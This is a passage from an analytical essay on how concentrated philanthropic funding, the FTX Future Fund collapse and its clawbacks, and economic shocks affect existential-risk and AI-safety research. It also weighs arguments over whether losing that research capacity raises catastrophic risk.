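A reader of Todd's post pointed out that Open Philanthropy could easily have filled the gap. Todd guessed that it considered AI and engineered pandemics more pressing. He added that its staff had limited time, and that small grants in an unfamiliar area could take hours away from much larger ones elsewhere. A very large funder may therefore leave a $15 million gap unfilled even when it has the money.

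The case of Lightcone Infrastructure is smaller but better documented. Lightcone runs the forum LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley that it converted from a hotel bought for $16.5 million. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas, including "rationality community building", meaning projects that bring together people who want to reason better, many of whom worry about AI. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* reproduces much of the appeal that Lightcone published later that year. Lightcone wrote that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund it, although most of Open Philanthropy's staff working on AI and existential risk still thought LessWrong well worth funding.

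That account comes from Lightcone, which was asking for money at the time. Lightcone attributed the decision to concern for Moskovitz's reputation, while Good Ventures mainly cited being overstretched in its announcement. On either explanation, a grantee could lose funding even if the specialist staff viewed it favourably.

Lightcone's budget fell from about $8 million a year to $3 million, mostly during 2023, before Good Ventures' announcement. Much of the fall came from the loss of FTX's money, about half of which Lightcone had to return. Good Ventures' withdrawal then removed the most likely source of money to restore the budget. Lightcone survived the loss of these two large funders partly by relying on two other very rich donors, the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and McCaleb. Each had given $1 million in 2023, and together their donations equalled about two-thirds of the reduced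 annual budget.

Moskovitz has since returned as a donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2026 shows two amounts for Lightcone. If they are in the same order as the funders' names, as they appear to be, $3,011,000 is from Moskovitz, which is about a year's spending at the reduced level. Lightcone could benefit from his return only because it had not closed in 2024.

A major donor's change of mind can damage a field as much as a recession can. A recession hits many donors and charities at once, and giving normally recovers. When one donor leaves, the others are as rich as before and could fill the gap, but they may choose not to, especially if they take the departure as a sign that something is wrong with the grantees. A grantee can watch for a donor's financial losses by following the share price of the donor's company, but it has no similar warning that a foundation's board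 is losing interest.

### Whose values the money supports

Concentrated funding may also affect what the field studies. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates existential-risk research. It combines three beliefs: that humanity should be free to turn itself into something better, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that protecting the very long-term future matters more than almost anything else. Someone who accepts all three may count both extinction in a nuclear war and a peaceful, fair society that stopped developing new technology for a billion years as existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree.

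Cremer and Kemp object that a small and unrepresentative group is defining a danger to everyone. Billionaires and millionaires supply a disproportionate share of the field's money and often sit on its advisory boards. Its ideas also resemble those popular in Silicon Valley, where much of that money was made. Cremer and Kemp point out that the field's scholars deliberately seek influence over governments and the United Nations, where unusual views can do more harm than in a seminar. If the scholars' assumptions are wrong, their advice could increase the danger. Cremer and Kemp want the field to separate the study of catastrophes from theories about the ideal future, use a wider range of methods, and let citizens deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

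Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the beliefs are rare is suggestive but thin. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief. A 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association found that 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp themselves say the field needs much better surveys of the public.

It is harder to show that donors are responsible. Nick Bostrom published his definition of existential risk in 2002, when the subject had almost no funding, so rich donors did not commission it. They may still have decided which ideas grew. Todd estimated in 2024 that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers, put over 60% of their resources for catastrophic risk into AI or related problems and almost nothing into nuclear security. That split could reflect donors' tastes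 or a sincere and correct judgement that AI is the greater danger, and spending totals alone don't show which.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists offer some evidence on both sides. In the 2026 round, two charities that work on extending human life received about $2.1 million, or 3% of the total, which fits the description of the field as transhumanist. But the round also funded the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American research group, and a European centre for non-profit law. The 2025 round was less balanced. The fund had expected the Fairness and Freedom groups to direct $2 million to $4 million each, but Fairness directed $1.8 million and Freedom $14 million. Tallinn's valuations of the recommenders are one of the inputs in these totals, so a donor who appoints a diverse panel can still give some members much more to spend than others.

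Donors could also narrow research without refusing any grants, if researchers avoid work that might offend them. When Cremer and Kemp released an early version of their paper in 2021, Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Cremer wrote at the time that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, largely for fear of upsetting funders. The donors evidently did not prevent criticism from inside institutes they supported. The fear alone may still have discouraged other critics, but this effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write.

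Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who teaches a course on the end of the world at Tufts University, attributes the donors' influence to a lack of competition. Few organised groups lobby about dangers that seem decades away, so anyone willing to spend money on such dangers can have an outsized effect on public debate. He expects scholars to be drawn to these donors and become reluctant to contradict them. Drezner is contemptuous of longtermism and of billionaires who "read a lot of bad science fiction". His contempt is not evidence, but his explanation does not depend on it and would apply equally to donors whose ideas he respected.

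Drezner wants other philanthropic foundations to fund rival ideas about existential risk. That would make funding less concentrated and might broaden the research, but it would only partly satisfy Cremer and Kemp, because the public could still have no say even if twenty foundations funded the field.

### What a dominant donor can do

Defenders of the present arrangement can point out that one determined donor can support work that a committee or public agency would refuse. In 2026 Tallinn and Moskovitz together gave about $1.5 million to PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. AI companies and science ministries seem unlikely to have funded that. The early Singularity Institute needed the same kind of donor. This is a good argument for having some donors who answer to nobody, but not for having one of them supply 72% of the money.

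How quickly a funder makes decisions has even less to do with its dominance. Coefficient Giving promises decisions within three months on its open programmes for training, events and similar work. BlueDot Impact, a much smaller grantmaker, decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average. But BlueDot got over a third of the $71 million it has raised from Coefficient Giving, so part of the money it grants quickly comes indirectly from the larger funder.

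Smaller donors can also make long commitments. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million for AI safety over three to seven years. A donor's size probably helps most with expertise and very large projects. Coefficient Giving has 43 people on its AI grant teams, while the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one full-time employee for an estimated $15 million of grants in 2025. A large team can investigate difficult proposals, support an organisation for years as it grows, and found a new institute without first persuading other funders. If Coefficient Giving's money were divided among ten foundations, each would need its own specialists, and applicants would have to write ten proposals.

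### Comparison with science philanthropy

American science in general has a very different mix of donors. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) used tax forms from 2010 to 2019 to trace 926,124 grants worth $208 billion to universities and research institutions. The top 200 funders gave 66% of the money, but the Gates Foundation gave only about $6.5 billion, or roughly 3%. If no funder gave more than that, the sum of squared shares is at most about 0.03, equivalent to at least 32 equal funders. More than 7,000 other funders gave at least $1 million each over the decade. Harvard alone received money from 372 foundations in 2019.

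This comparison understates how much individual scientific fields can depend on a few donors, because it combines every subject. Research on a single rare disease, for example, may depend on one foundation as heavily as AI safety does. Much of the money also pays for things other than research, such as buildings and scholarships. A fairer comparison would be between existential-risk research and fields of a similar size and age, but nobody appears to have made one.

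Ordinary science funders are also fairly steady. Shekhtman and colleagues found that 69% of grant relationships continued a year later, and that those that had lasted seven years had a nearly 90% chance of lasting another. An organisation whose only donor had supported it for seven years would still face about a 1 in 10 chance of losing all its support in the next year. With ten such donors who gave equal amounts and decided independently, it would expect to lose about one, and the other nine could keep it open.

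Donors do not decide independently, though. Two funders who supported the same recipient were 135 times as likely to share another recipient as two funders picked at random. FAR.AI, an AI-safety research group in California, is an example from the field. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters for the money it raised in 2025, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended only $919,000 that year, about 3% of the total, and made most of it conditional on other donations. CSET started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped giving, FAR.AI might therefore lose more than one of its five principal supporters.

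## What the collapse of FTX did to researchers and their projects

The field lost a very large donor almost overnight in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. A fund that had awarded $160 million in about six months shut down within days. The cause was fraud at the exchange, unrelated to the research, so the episode is the best available test of the third step of the dependence claim, that the field loses capacity which other funders do not replace and which is slow to rebuild. The test is imperfect because the fund was less than nine months old and few organisations had come to depend on it.

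### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund launched in late February 2022 to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. Its small team included Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, and the philosopher William MacAskill.

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner et al., 2022) reports 262 grants and investments by the end of June, worth about $132 million. More than 100 outsiders, whom the fund called regrantors, had budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and the fund usually approved their choices within 72 hours. They made 168 awards worth $31 million. An open call drew over 1,700 applications, and the fund supported 69 of them with about $26 million. Staff found the other 25 projects themselves,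 which received $73 million, more than half the total.

How quickly the fund approved a grant sometimes determined whether a person entered the field. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and recommended a grant so that Leach could work on biosecurity. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm.

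Biosecurity and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million, AI $20 million, and projects to build up the effective altruism movement $34 million. The 41 largest awards made up 83% of the total. The 119 smallest, each under $50,000, came to only $2 million, averaging about $17,000. A large foundation could have replaced all of those cheaply if it could find and assess 119 people quickly.

The total had reached $160 million by 1 September. The team resigned on 10 November, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), though Reuters dates the announcement to the following day, when FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote in their resignation letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

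### Money promised, paid and returned

The $160 million is the total awarded, and nobody has published a total for payments. EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry puts the grants made at around $100 million without explaining the difference. Some grants were due in instalments. At least one large offer was also turned down before the crash. The trustees of Our World in Data, a research site that publishes global statistics, declined a $7.5 million pledge from the fund after checking where the money came from, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022).

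The position of a recipient in November 2022 depended on how much had arrived and whether anyone would ask for it back.

| Recipient | Promised | Received | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctoral student at Cambridge | $158,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Our World in Data | $7.5m | Nothing | Nothing |
| ProPublica, an investigative newsroom | $5m | First instalment | Not public |
| GiveWell, through an intermediary | $1.5m | $1.5m | $625,000 |
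| Effective Ventures, a group of charities | Not public | $26.8m in 2022 | $26.8m |

ProPublica's grant came from the Bankman-Fried brothers' family foundation, so it was outside the Future Fund's $160 million. The overall figure for returned money isn't limited to the Future Fund either. An examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court found in 2024 that FTX had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them. *FTX Examiner Report* quotes this finding; it is by Molly, who was Open Philanthropy's managing counsel and posts under her first name. The examiner was counting from a list of over 1,200 donations by the whole FTX group, so subtracting $70 million from $160 million would give a meaningless number.

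### Clawback

*Clawback* is the recovery of money that a bankrupt company paid out before it failed. Suppose a company owes its customers $100 million and has $60 million left. Each customer can get back 60 cents on the dollar. If the company gave $10 million to charity a month earlier, when it had $70 million, returning the gift would raise that to 70 cents. The charity may have spent the money well, but bankruptcy law mainly protects the customers, who got nothing for it.

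*Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), which Molly wrote for worried grantees in the first days after the bankruptcy filing, describes two kinds of claim. A *preference claim* covers payments made in the 90 days before bankruptcy (here, from about mid-August 2022). A *fraudulent conveyance claim* covers the previous two years and alleges that the company moved assets out of its creditors' reach. It is harder to prove, but it can succeed even against an innocent recipient. The Future Fund was less than two years old, so in principle every grant it had paid was exposed to such a claim.

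Grantees who were still waiting for their money could file a claim if they had a binding agreement, since they might count as unsecured creditors. But it was unclear whether anything would be left for people who had never deposited money at FTX.

In February 2023 FTX's new management asked recipients of its donations to return the money by the end of the month and threatened legal action against those who did not. Its lawyers pursued the largest donations first. They eventually concluded that the smallest were not worth the cost of recovering, but many people with grants under $50,000 had already received demand letters.

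Repayment terms varied widely. Effective Ventures repaid everything it had received in 2022. GiveWell had passed its $1.5 million on to other charities months before the crash. GiveWell and the intermediary each agreed to repay half, less legal and administrative costs, and GiveWell paid its $625,000 from unrestricted funds. The settlement protected the charities that had received the money, which probably mattered a lot to them.

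Lightcone Infrastructure had spent or committed nearly all of its FTX grants when the exchange failed, and by early 2023 it had run out of money. Open Philanthropy declined its request for help paying for a settlement with FTX. FTX rejected Lightcone's first offer and took it to court before they agreed that Lightcone would repay about half of the grant money.

The deadline for FTX to bring new claims passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* told recipients they should then be safe, unless FTX had already sued them or they had agreed to an extension. A grantee in New Zealand replied that the limit there was six years. Another had waited for the deadline and then donated the whole grant to global health charities, so existential-risk research lost the money even though FTX never collected it.

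The uncertainty itself made planning difficult, because a charity with $500,000 in the bank could not safely plan to spend it if a court might order it to pay the money back. A bankruptcy lawyer told Reuters in 2023 that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him, and that many would wait to see how the case developed.

### A student, a small charity and a large one

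Korbinian Kettnaker started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The Future Fund had promised him $158,000 for fees and living costs but had not yet paid it. Howcroft (2023) reports in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that his college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February. He had less than twelve weeks after FTX collapsed to replace several years of income, in the middle of an academic year, when most scholarship competitions are closed. There is no record of whether he went back.

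He was one of at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants above $100,000. Howcroft puts the total of announced awards to university projects at more than $13 million. Established professors were much better placed than Kettnaker. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, had a $1.5 million award for work on AI alignment. Without it, he would have lost students and assistants but presumably not his job. At Toronto, the money had supported a platform that collects social scientists' forecasts of research results. According to The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*, the university was preparing to comply with a request for repayment. Universities can absorb a loss of that size, but the project may not survive it.

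The Center on Long-Term Risk is a small charity that studies how advanced AI might cause suffering on an enormous scale. In its appeal for 2023, it announced a short-term funding shortfall. It had cut its planned budget by 30%, and staff had taken voluntary pay cuts, which extended the time its money would last to six months. It asked for at least $750,000 to extend that to nine months, so that it would have time to apply to a large institutional funder. The request implies costs of around $250,000 a month after the cuts.

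The appeal attributes the shortfall to "recent events" and never names FTX, but circumstantial evidence suggests a connection. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry lists the center as a past grantee of that foundation, then called Polaris Ventures. CryptoPotato reports that about $30 million of Polaris's $150 million was stuck in accounts at FTX. If Polaris cut its grants as a result, the collapse hurt the center through one of its donors, and a list of Future Fund grantees would not show this effect. This is likely but unconfirmed, and the fall in technology shares and cryptocurrency that year could have caused part of the shortfall.

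The center survived, but with losses of a kind that counts of closures rarely capture. Its staff seem to have absorbed much of the shock through lower pay, and it expected to scale back its planned events and fellowships unless it could add staff.

Several larger projects, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, were legally part of Effective Ventures. Effective Ventures reports in *EV updates* that it paid FTX $26,786,503. All of this came either from the original FTX money or from donors who supported using their money for the settlement, so new donations to its projects would not go to FTX's creditors. The projects kept running, but Effective Ventures then decided to split into independent organisations over one or two years, because the crisis had shown the drawbacks of having so many projects share one legal entity.

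An organisation that received over a hundred times as much as Kettnaker was promised kept its main activities intact, even after repaying all of it. It had other donors, lawyers and more than a year to negotiate. ProPublica was similarly well protected. When the later instalments for its reporting on pandemics and bioterrorism were in doubt, its managers told staff they would continue the work with other resources.

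### Emergency replacement funding

Open Philanthropy, the only funder large enough to take on most of the stranded projects, paused most new longtermist grants the same month. The pause covered AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy made exceptions for urgent requests that seemed very likely to meet its new standard, particularly small ones. It also honoured its existing promises and offered money where a core grantee would otherwise face serious disruption. Its established grantees therefore had more secure funding that winter than people whose only funder had been FTX.

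Soon afterwards Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees in those three areas. Grantees could apply if their money had never arrived, or if they wanted to set aside what they had received in case they had to return it. Applicants filled in a short form, mostly reusing their original proposal. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner for urgent cases, but warned that some replies might take longer.

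Open Philanthropy judged these applicants by the same rising standard as everyone else, though it gave some weight to continuity. It expected to reject some of them, possibly "a sizeable fraction". It does not seem to have published how many it funded, and a reader who asked five months later apparently got no public answer.

Readers of the two announcements disagreed about how much of the lost funding another funder should replace. One urged Open Philanthropy to spend considerably more for about a year, so that good projects had time to find new donors. Another replied that FTX's approval did not make a project worth funding, and that three months of pay would help people in weaker projects move on. A third suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about. This would have taken little effort and avoided repeating months of assessment,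 since the projects and people had not changed since October.

### The stake in Anthropic

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. But $500 million of that was an investment in shares of the AI company Anthropic, so the total makes FTX's philanthropy for AI safety look many times larger than it was.

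Anthropic was also protected because FTX had bought shares in it rather than giving it money. FTX's new managers could sell those shares to other investors and leave the cash with the company. If FTX had given $5 million to a charity, the managers had nothing to sell.

The managers of the bankruptcy sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million in 2024, according to the New York accountants' society NYSSCPA, and the rest later that year for roughly $450 million. The total, more than $1.3 billion, was over eight times what the Future Fund had awarded. The money went into the pool for creditors. It was never Bankman-Fried's to give away, since a jury had by then convicted him of stealing from his customers. By autumn 2023, the lawyers and other experts handling the bankruptcy had charged more than $320 million, about twice the Future Fund's total.

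### How much capacity was lost for good

The fund's staff thought their grants varied a lot in how easily other donors could have replaced them. They expected other donors to fund most of the best projects that staff had found themselves, and their experience of the first few months was consistent with this. But they believed they would have missed most of the regrantors' projects on their own. Open Philanthropy would presumably have missed many of them too.

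That winter, Open Philanthropy reviewed its own past grants and found that about 55% by value would meet its new standard. If the same share of FTX's $160 million qualified, $72 million would have fallen short, or about $26 million if only the regrants and open-call awards were at risk. So perhaps $25 million to $70 million of planned work ended early or never started, though this is a rough guess. FTX's grants were more experimental than Open Philanthropy's, which would raise the figure. But recipients had already spent some of the money by November, and other donors could have rescued some of the projects that Open Philanthropy rejected, which would lower it.

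Most of that would not be a permanent loss of capacity. A student who misses a summer stipend may return the next year, and a researcher whose group closes can join another. Judging by these cases, FTX's collapse probably ended some early careers and more small projects, while established organisations shrank for a year or two and then recovered. I estimate, with little confidence, that the permanent loss was well below a tenth of the field's capacity at the time.

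Later growth in AI safety can't show whether the collapse did lasting damage, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and the attention it attracted brought in new people and money. Biosecurity got no similar boost. The Future Fund had put $30 million into biosecurity and recovery from catastrophe in about four months, nearly half of what Coefficient Giving reported for biosecurity in the whole of 2025. Any lasting damage would most likely be found in this field, but nobody seems to have looked for it there.

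Some fairly basic evidence is missing. AllSides' *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried’s Charitable Donations* (2023) notes that the gifts passed through so many sources and agreements that even FTX's new managers struggled to count them. A useful survey would ask each Future Fund grantee how much money they had received, how much they returned, who replaced the lost funding and what they were working on two years later. It would need to include unsuccessful applicants to Open Philanthropy's emergency call, since people who left the field are the least likely to have written about what happened.

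Even a reassuring survey would be weak evidence of what would happen if the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, failed. When the second-largest donor failed in 2022, a larger one was still there to review its grantees, but no larger funder could do that for Coefficient Giving's grantees.

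## Whether losing the research would raise the risk

FTX's collapse ended careers and small projects, but that alone does not make a catastrophe more likely. An event that puts researchers out of work may also slow the technology they were worried about. The fourth step of the dependence claim, that losing research capacity increases the danger, therefore needs a separate argument.

### The disruption argument

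The case for that step has four premises:

1. Existential-risk research lowers the chance of catastrophe.
2. A shock to the economy, or to a donor, leaves less of that research finished by the time a danger arrives.
3. Nobody outside the field does the missing work in time.
4. The shock does not delay or reduce the danger enough to compensate.

Together these imply that the shock raises the risk. This section assumes for now that the research works, though there are serious doubts about that. Other donors replaced little of the MacArthur Foundation's money for nuclear security, which gives some support to the idea that lost work can stay undone.

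The timing of research matters as well as the amount. A method of stopping a pandemic is useless if it is ready a year too late, but having it ten years early may be worth little more than having it just in time. A shock that reduces research but also delays the danger could therefore do harm, do good or make no difference. Most of the debate has been about which of these is most likely.

### Economic trouble as a risk factor

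Toby Ord uses the term *existential risk factor* for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, whether or not it could cause one by itself. He took the idea from public health, where researchers break down ill health by disease but also estimate how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked.

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord applies this method to war between great powers. He guesses that removing any chance of such a war would cut existential risk over the next century by about a tenth. Since he puts the total risk at 1 in 6, that would be a cut of about 1.7 percentage points. He puts the risk from asteroids far below 1%, so a diplomat who eases tension between China and the United States might do more for humanity's survival than an astronomer who tracks asteroids.

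The contributions of different risk factors can overlap, so their shares of the total risk can add up to more than 100%. If either peace or a larger safety field would have prevented the same disaster, that disaster is counted in full for both.

Ord suspects that much of climate change's contribution to existential risk comes from using up governments' capacity to solve other problems, and he puts the whole contribution at between 0.1% and 1%. A recession may have a similar effect. A finance ministry busy rescuing banks may have no time for pandemic plans, which would add to the danger even if every research budget survived.

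Ord is sceptical of stories in which two rare disasters coincide. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. This is a weak objection to the disruption argument, because funding shocks are common. MacArthur announced its departure in 2021 and FTX failed in 2022. The shock and the catastrophe also don't have to coincide, since work that nobody does this year may be needed ten years later.

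Ord also calls his own idea dangerous, because people could use it to justify popular, general work instead of neglected work on particular threats. Better education, for example, probably reduces existential risk a little, and so might many other good things. The same caution applies to prosperity. Even if a strong economy helps pay for the research, a donor worried about engineered pandemics would probably do better to fund pandemic research than to try to raise economic growth.

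In *The Precipice*, Ord lists global economic stagnation among the stressors that are easy to recognise as risk factors. Aschenbrenner similarly concluded in a 2020 draft on growth that even a short period of stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. Michael Aird, who wrote several commentaries on Ord's book, thought this was probably right but far from certain. He suggested that faster growth might protect humanity when the starting rate is very low but endanger it when the rate is already high. For example, going from no growth to 2% a year might calm conflicts over shrinking incomes, while going from 4% to 6% might bring new weapons before anyone had learned to control them.

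Ord's position may be close to Aird's. When an interviewer asked him in 2020 about the overall effect of economic growth, he said he did not know whether a little more growth would be good or bad. He thought the effect was small compared with that of work aimed directly at existential risks.

### Whether slower growth buys time

In an early discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggested that greater wealth makes the world safer by supporting specialists who study risks. Another thought it was not obvious that wealth would help these "risk-fighters" more than it helped "risk-creators". A third cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's quip about the falling price of computing, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by a point every 18 months.

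Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that economic growth would help unsafe AI more than it would help the work of making AI safe. He expected safety work to be mathematical, with each insight depending on the one before, so that ten people could not do in one year what one person could do in ten. He thought unsafe AI would be easier to build out of separate pieces, which different teams could work on at the same time, and would gain more from faster computers. Growth would help with both because it pays for more teams and more computers. Yudkowsky said he would rather live in a world where unsafe AI was due in 2055 than one where it was due in 2035.

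He acknowledged that growth produces more money for safety, but wrote that it also produces more for the rest of AI research, and that most AI research pushes in the unsafe direction. He did not propose sabotaging the economy, which he thought would be risky and achieve very little. His practical question was whether a decent person should take a chance to help the world economy grow.

The disagreement depends on how many researchers a slump removes and how long it delays the dangerous technology. Suppose ten researchers are working on a safety problem and the technology is 20 years away, so they would put in 200 researcher-years before it arrives. A slump then removes three of them for good and delays the technology by four years. The remaining seven put in 168 researcher-years over 24 years, which is 16% less. To reach 200 researcher-years in that time, the field would have to keep about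 8.3 researchers (200 ÷ 24). If it kept only seven, the delay would have to be about 8.6 years.

This calculation assumes that progress is proportional to headcount. If discoveries have to come one after another, as Yudkowsky feared, extra researchers add little and progress depends mainly on the number of years. The same slump then helps, because it gives the field 24 years instead of 20. The table also includes an intermediate case, where progress is proportional to the square root of headcount, so four times as many researchers work only twice as fast.

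| How yearly progress depends on headcount | Ten researchers for 20 years | Seven researchers for 24 years | Effect of the slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 200 | 168 | 16% less progress |
| Square root | 63.2 | 63.5 | Almost none |
| Not at all | 20 | 24 | 20% more progress |

Real research falls between the top and bottom rows. Open Philanthropy believed that much of the Future of Humanity Institute's best work came from Nick Bostrom alone, and in a field like that, losing junior staff sets research back less than you would expect from the number who leave. But much AI-safety research now consists of experiments on existing AI systems. Many teams can run these experiments at once, and extra years before the systems exist help them little. That puts the field nearer to the top row than Yudkowsky expected in 2013.

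The speed of recovery matters too. Suppose the slump delays the technology by only one year, but the field takes three years to rehire its three lost researchers. The total is then 7 × 3 + 10 × 18 = 201 researcher-years, slightly more than the 200 without the slump. If rebuilding takes eight years, the total falls to 186. A slump that would otherwise do no harm can therefore reduce the total research if capacity is slow to rebuild, as the third step of the dependence claim asserts.

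### Replies to Yudkowsky

Katja Grace, a researcher who has studied the timing of AI progress, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought growth would have the opposite effect from the one he described. She argued that if the economy grows while the population stays the same, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do in sequence work that once needed several people in parallel, which helps research that is hard to divide up.

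In the example, suppose growth makes each researcher twice as productive but halves the time until the danger arrives. Ten researchers then do twice as much work a year for 10 years instead of 20, so the total is still equivalent to 200 researcher-years. One person can also develop a chain of ideas as far as before. Yudkowsky would be right only if growth sped up computers and engineering more than it sped up thinking. That is possible, as Grace acknowledged, but it needs a separate argument. Some products of growth help people think, such as a self-driving car that saves a mathematician an hour a day, but cheaper computer chips may not help with a proof.

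Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, reached a more neutral conclusion in *On progress and prosperity* (2014). He agreed that progress had made people's lives much better, but doubted that its speed mattered much in the very long run. If the world of 1800 had magically turned into the world of 1900, he wrote, the nineteenth century would have been more pleasant to live through, and then much the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. People create most of the threats that could permanently change the future, so faster progress brings forward both the threats and the means of dealing with them, at almost the same rate.

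Christiano considered progress in the right order, with remedies arriving before threats, about ten times as important as progress in general. On this view, a slump that slowed everything equally would have little effect on long-run risk, but a shock that slowed only the remedies would be serious.

One reader objected that the timing of some threats does not depend on technological progress. An asteroid will arrive in a particular year however advanced humanity is, so a slump that delays the telescopes leaves people less prepared. Christiano agreed in principle but put the chance of such events below 0.01% a year, even including hostile aliens.

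Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn leads to a similar neutral result. Most balls are harmless, but a black one stands for a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that faster growth seems only to mean faster drawing, since it does not change how many balls are black. But this leaves out the possibility, on which the disruption argument depends, that research helps people recognise a black ball before they draw it.

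Another reader of Yudkowsky's post gave his chain of claims less than a 1% chance of being true, because so many of them had to hold at once. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough conditions for it, even an event that has already happened, such as the Moon landing. Both points apply to the disruption argument. If its four premises were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four held would be 24%. But the premises are not independent, and a shock could also raise the risk in other ways, such as by making war more likely.

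### An ordinary recession

The claim that a slump slows dangerous technology is strongest in a general recession, when companies and charities lose money together. The recession of 2008–09 allows a rough estimate of the delay. Compared with 2008, American companies spent about 3% less on research and development in 2009 and about 4% less in 2010, before adjusting for inflation, according to National Science Foundation surveys. If dangerous technologies slowed down in proportion, they lost 7% of a year's work, or just under four weeks. For the ten researchers in the example, that adds 0.7 researcher-years.

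Total American giving was down by about 7% in the first year of the recession and 13% in the second. A field that lost income at those rates would lose about 2 researcher-years and end up worse off. Foundation grants fell by only about 2%, so a field that depended on them would lose 0.4 researcher-years over two such years and end up slightly ahead.

The direction of the effect therefore depends on what kind of donors the field has, but its size is below 1% of the field's work either way. These figures are crude. Both falls would be larger if measured against the growth expected before the recession, and hardly any corporate research is dangerous, so the total may not reflect changes in the dangerous part. Even so, an ordinary recession seems unlikely to change existential risk much through research budgets.

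A fall in technology shares can shrink donors' fortunes without delaying the development of AI. Microsoft announced a further investment of several billion dollars in OpenAI in January 2023, despite the crash of 2022.

A slump also cannot postpone dangers that already exist, such as the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that faster growth shortens the time the world spends at each level of technology. A slump lengthens that time, which raises the total risk of war if each year with today's weapons carries its own chance of one.

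Governments can shield dangerous programmes from a weak economy too. The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s, while its economy stagnated. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that a cold war between the United States and China could slow growth while speeding up military technology. Another expected voters in a long slump to accept more technological risk in the hope of restoring growth, and to become less willing to listen to or fund people who urged caution. This seems plausible, although there is little direct evidence for it.

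### The loss of one donor

A single donor's departure rarely delays the technology, so the field rarely gets extra time to make up for the lost research. Suppose a donor leaves, the field loses three of its ten researchers, and the technology still arrives in 20 years. The field puts in 140 researcher-years instead of 200, a loss of 30%. Under the square-root assumption, the loss of progress is 16%. The departure is harmless only if headcount has no effect on progress, and even then it brings no benefit.

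When a donor stops funding research on a risk, the danger itself usually remains. MacArthur's departure did not reduce the number of nuclear warheads, and FTX's bankruptcy did not delay ChatGPT. The clearest exception would be a donor who also funded the dangerous work. Open Philanthropy, for example, once donated to OpenAI, and a critic who believes that OpenAI has made the world more dangerous could argue that losing that donor earlier would have been an improvement.

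The damage also depends on which projects lose funding. A funder with less money can end its weakest grants first, as Open Philanthropy tried to do after the winter of 2022, so a 30% cut may remove much less than 30% of the useful work. When a donor leaves altogether, both strong and weak grantees lose their funding, and other funders have to quickly work out which ones are strong.

### A breakdown of the United States

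Most of the field's money comes from the United States, and some members of the effective altruism movement have asked what would happen if the country failed. On 7 January 2021, the day after a mob stormed the Capitol, Cullen O'Keefe's *EA and the possible decline of the US* (2021) set out some rough thoughts about the country's possible collapse, break-up or radical transformation. These ranged from a civil war or a coup to a peaceful division into several countries.

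O'Keefe put the chance of a collapse at more than 0.5% within 50 years. He did not think one was imminent or likely in the foreseeable future, and he doubted that preventing one should be among the movement's top priorities. Investors seemed calm, as American share prices were at record highs and the government could borrow at interest rates below inflation. But he could imagine an oligarchic government under which business did well while the public suffered, so calm markets are only limited reassurance.

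He suggested that large organisations open foreign branches, use banks outside the United States, keep their reserves in several currencies and partly in foreign assets, and plan how to move their operations abroad, though immigration rules might make it hard to move the staff. He thought the movement in Britain was probably large enough to survive an American collapse on its own.

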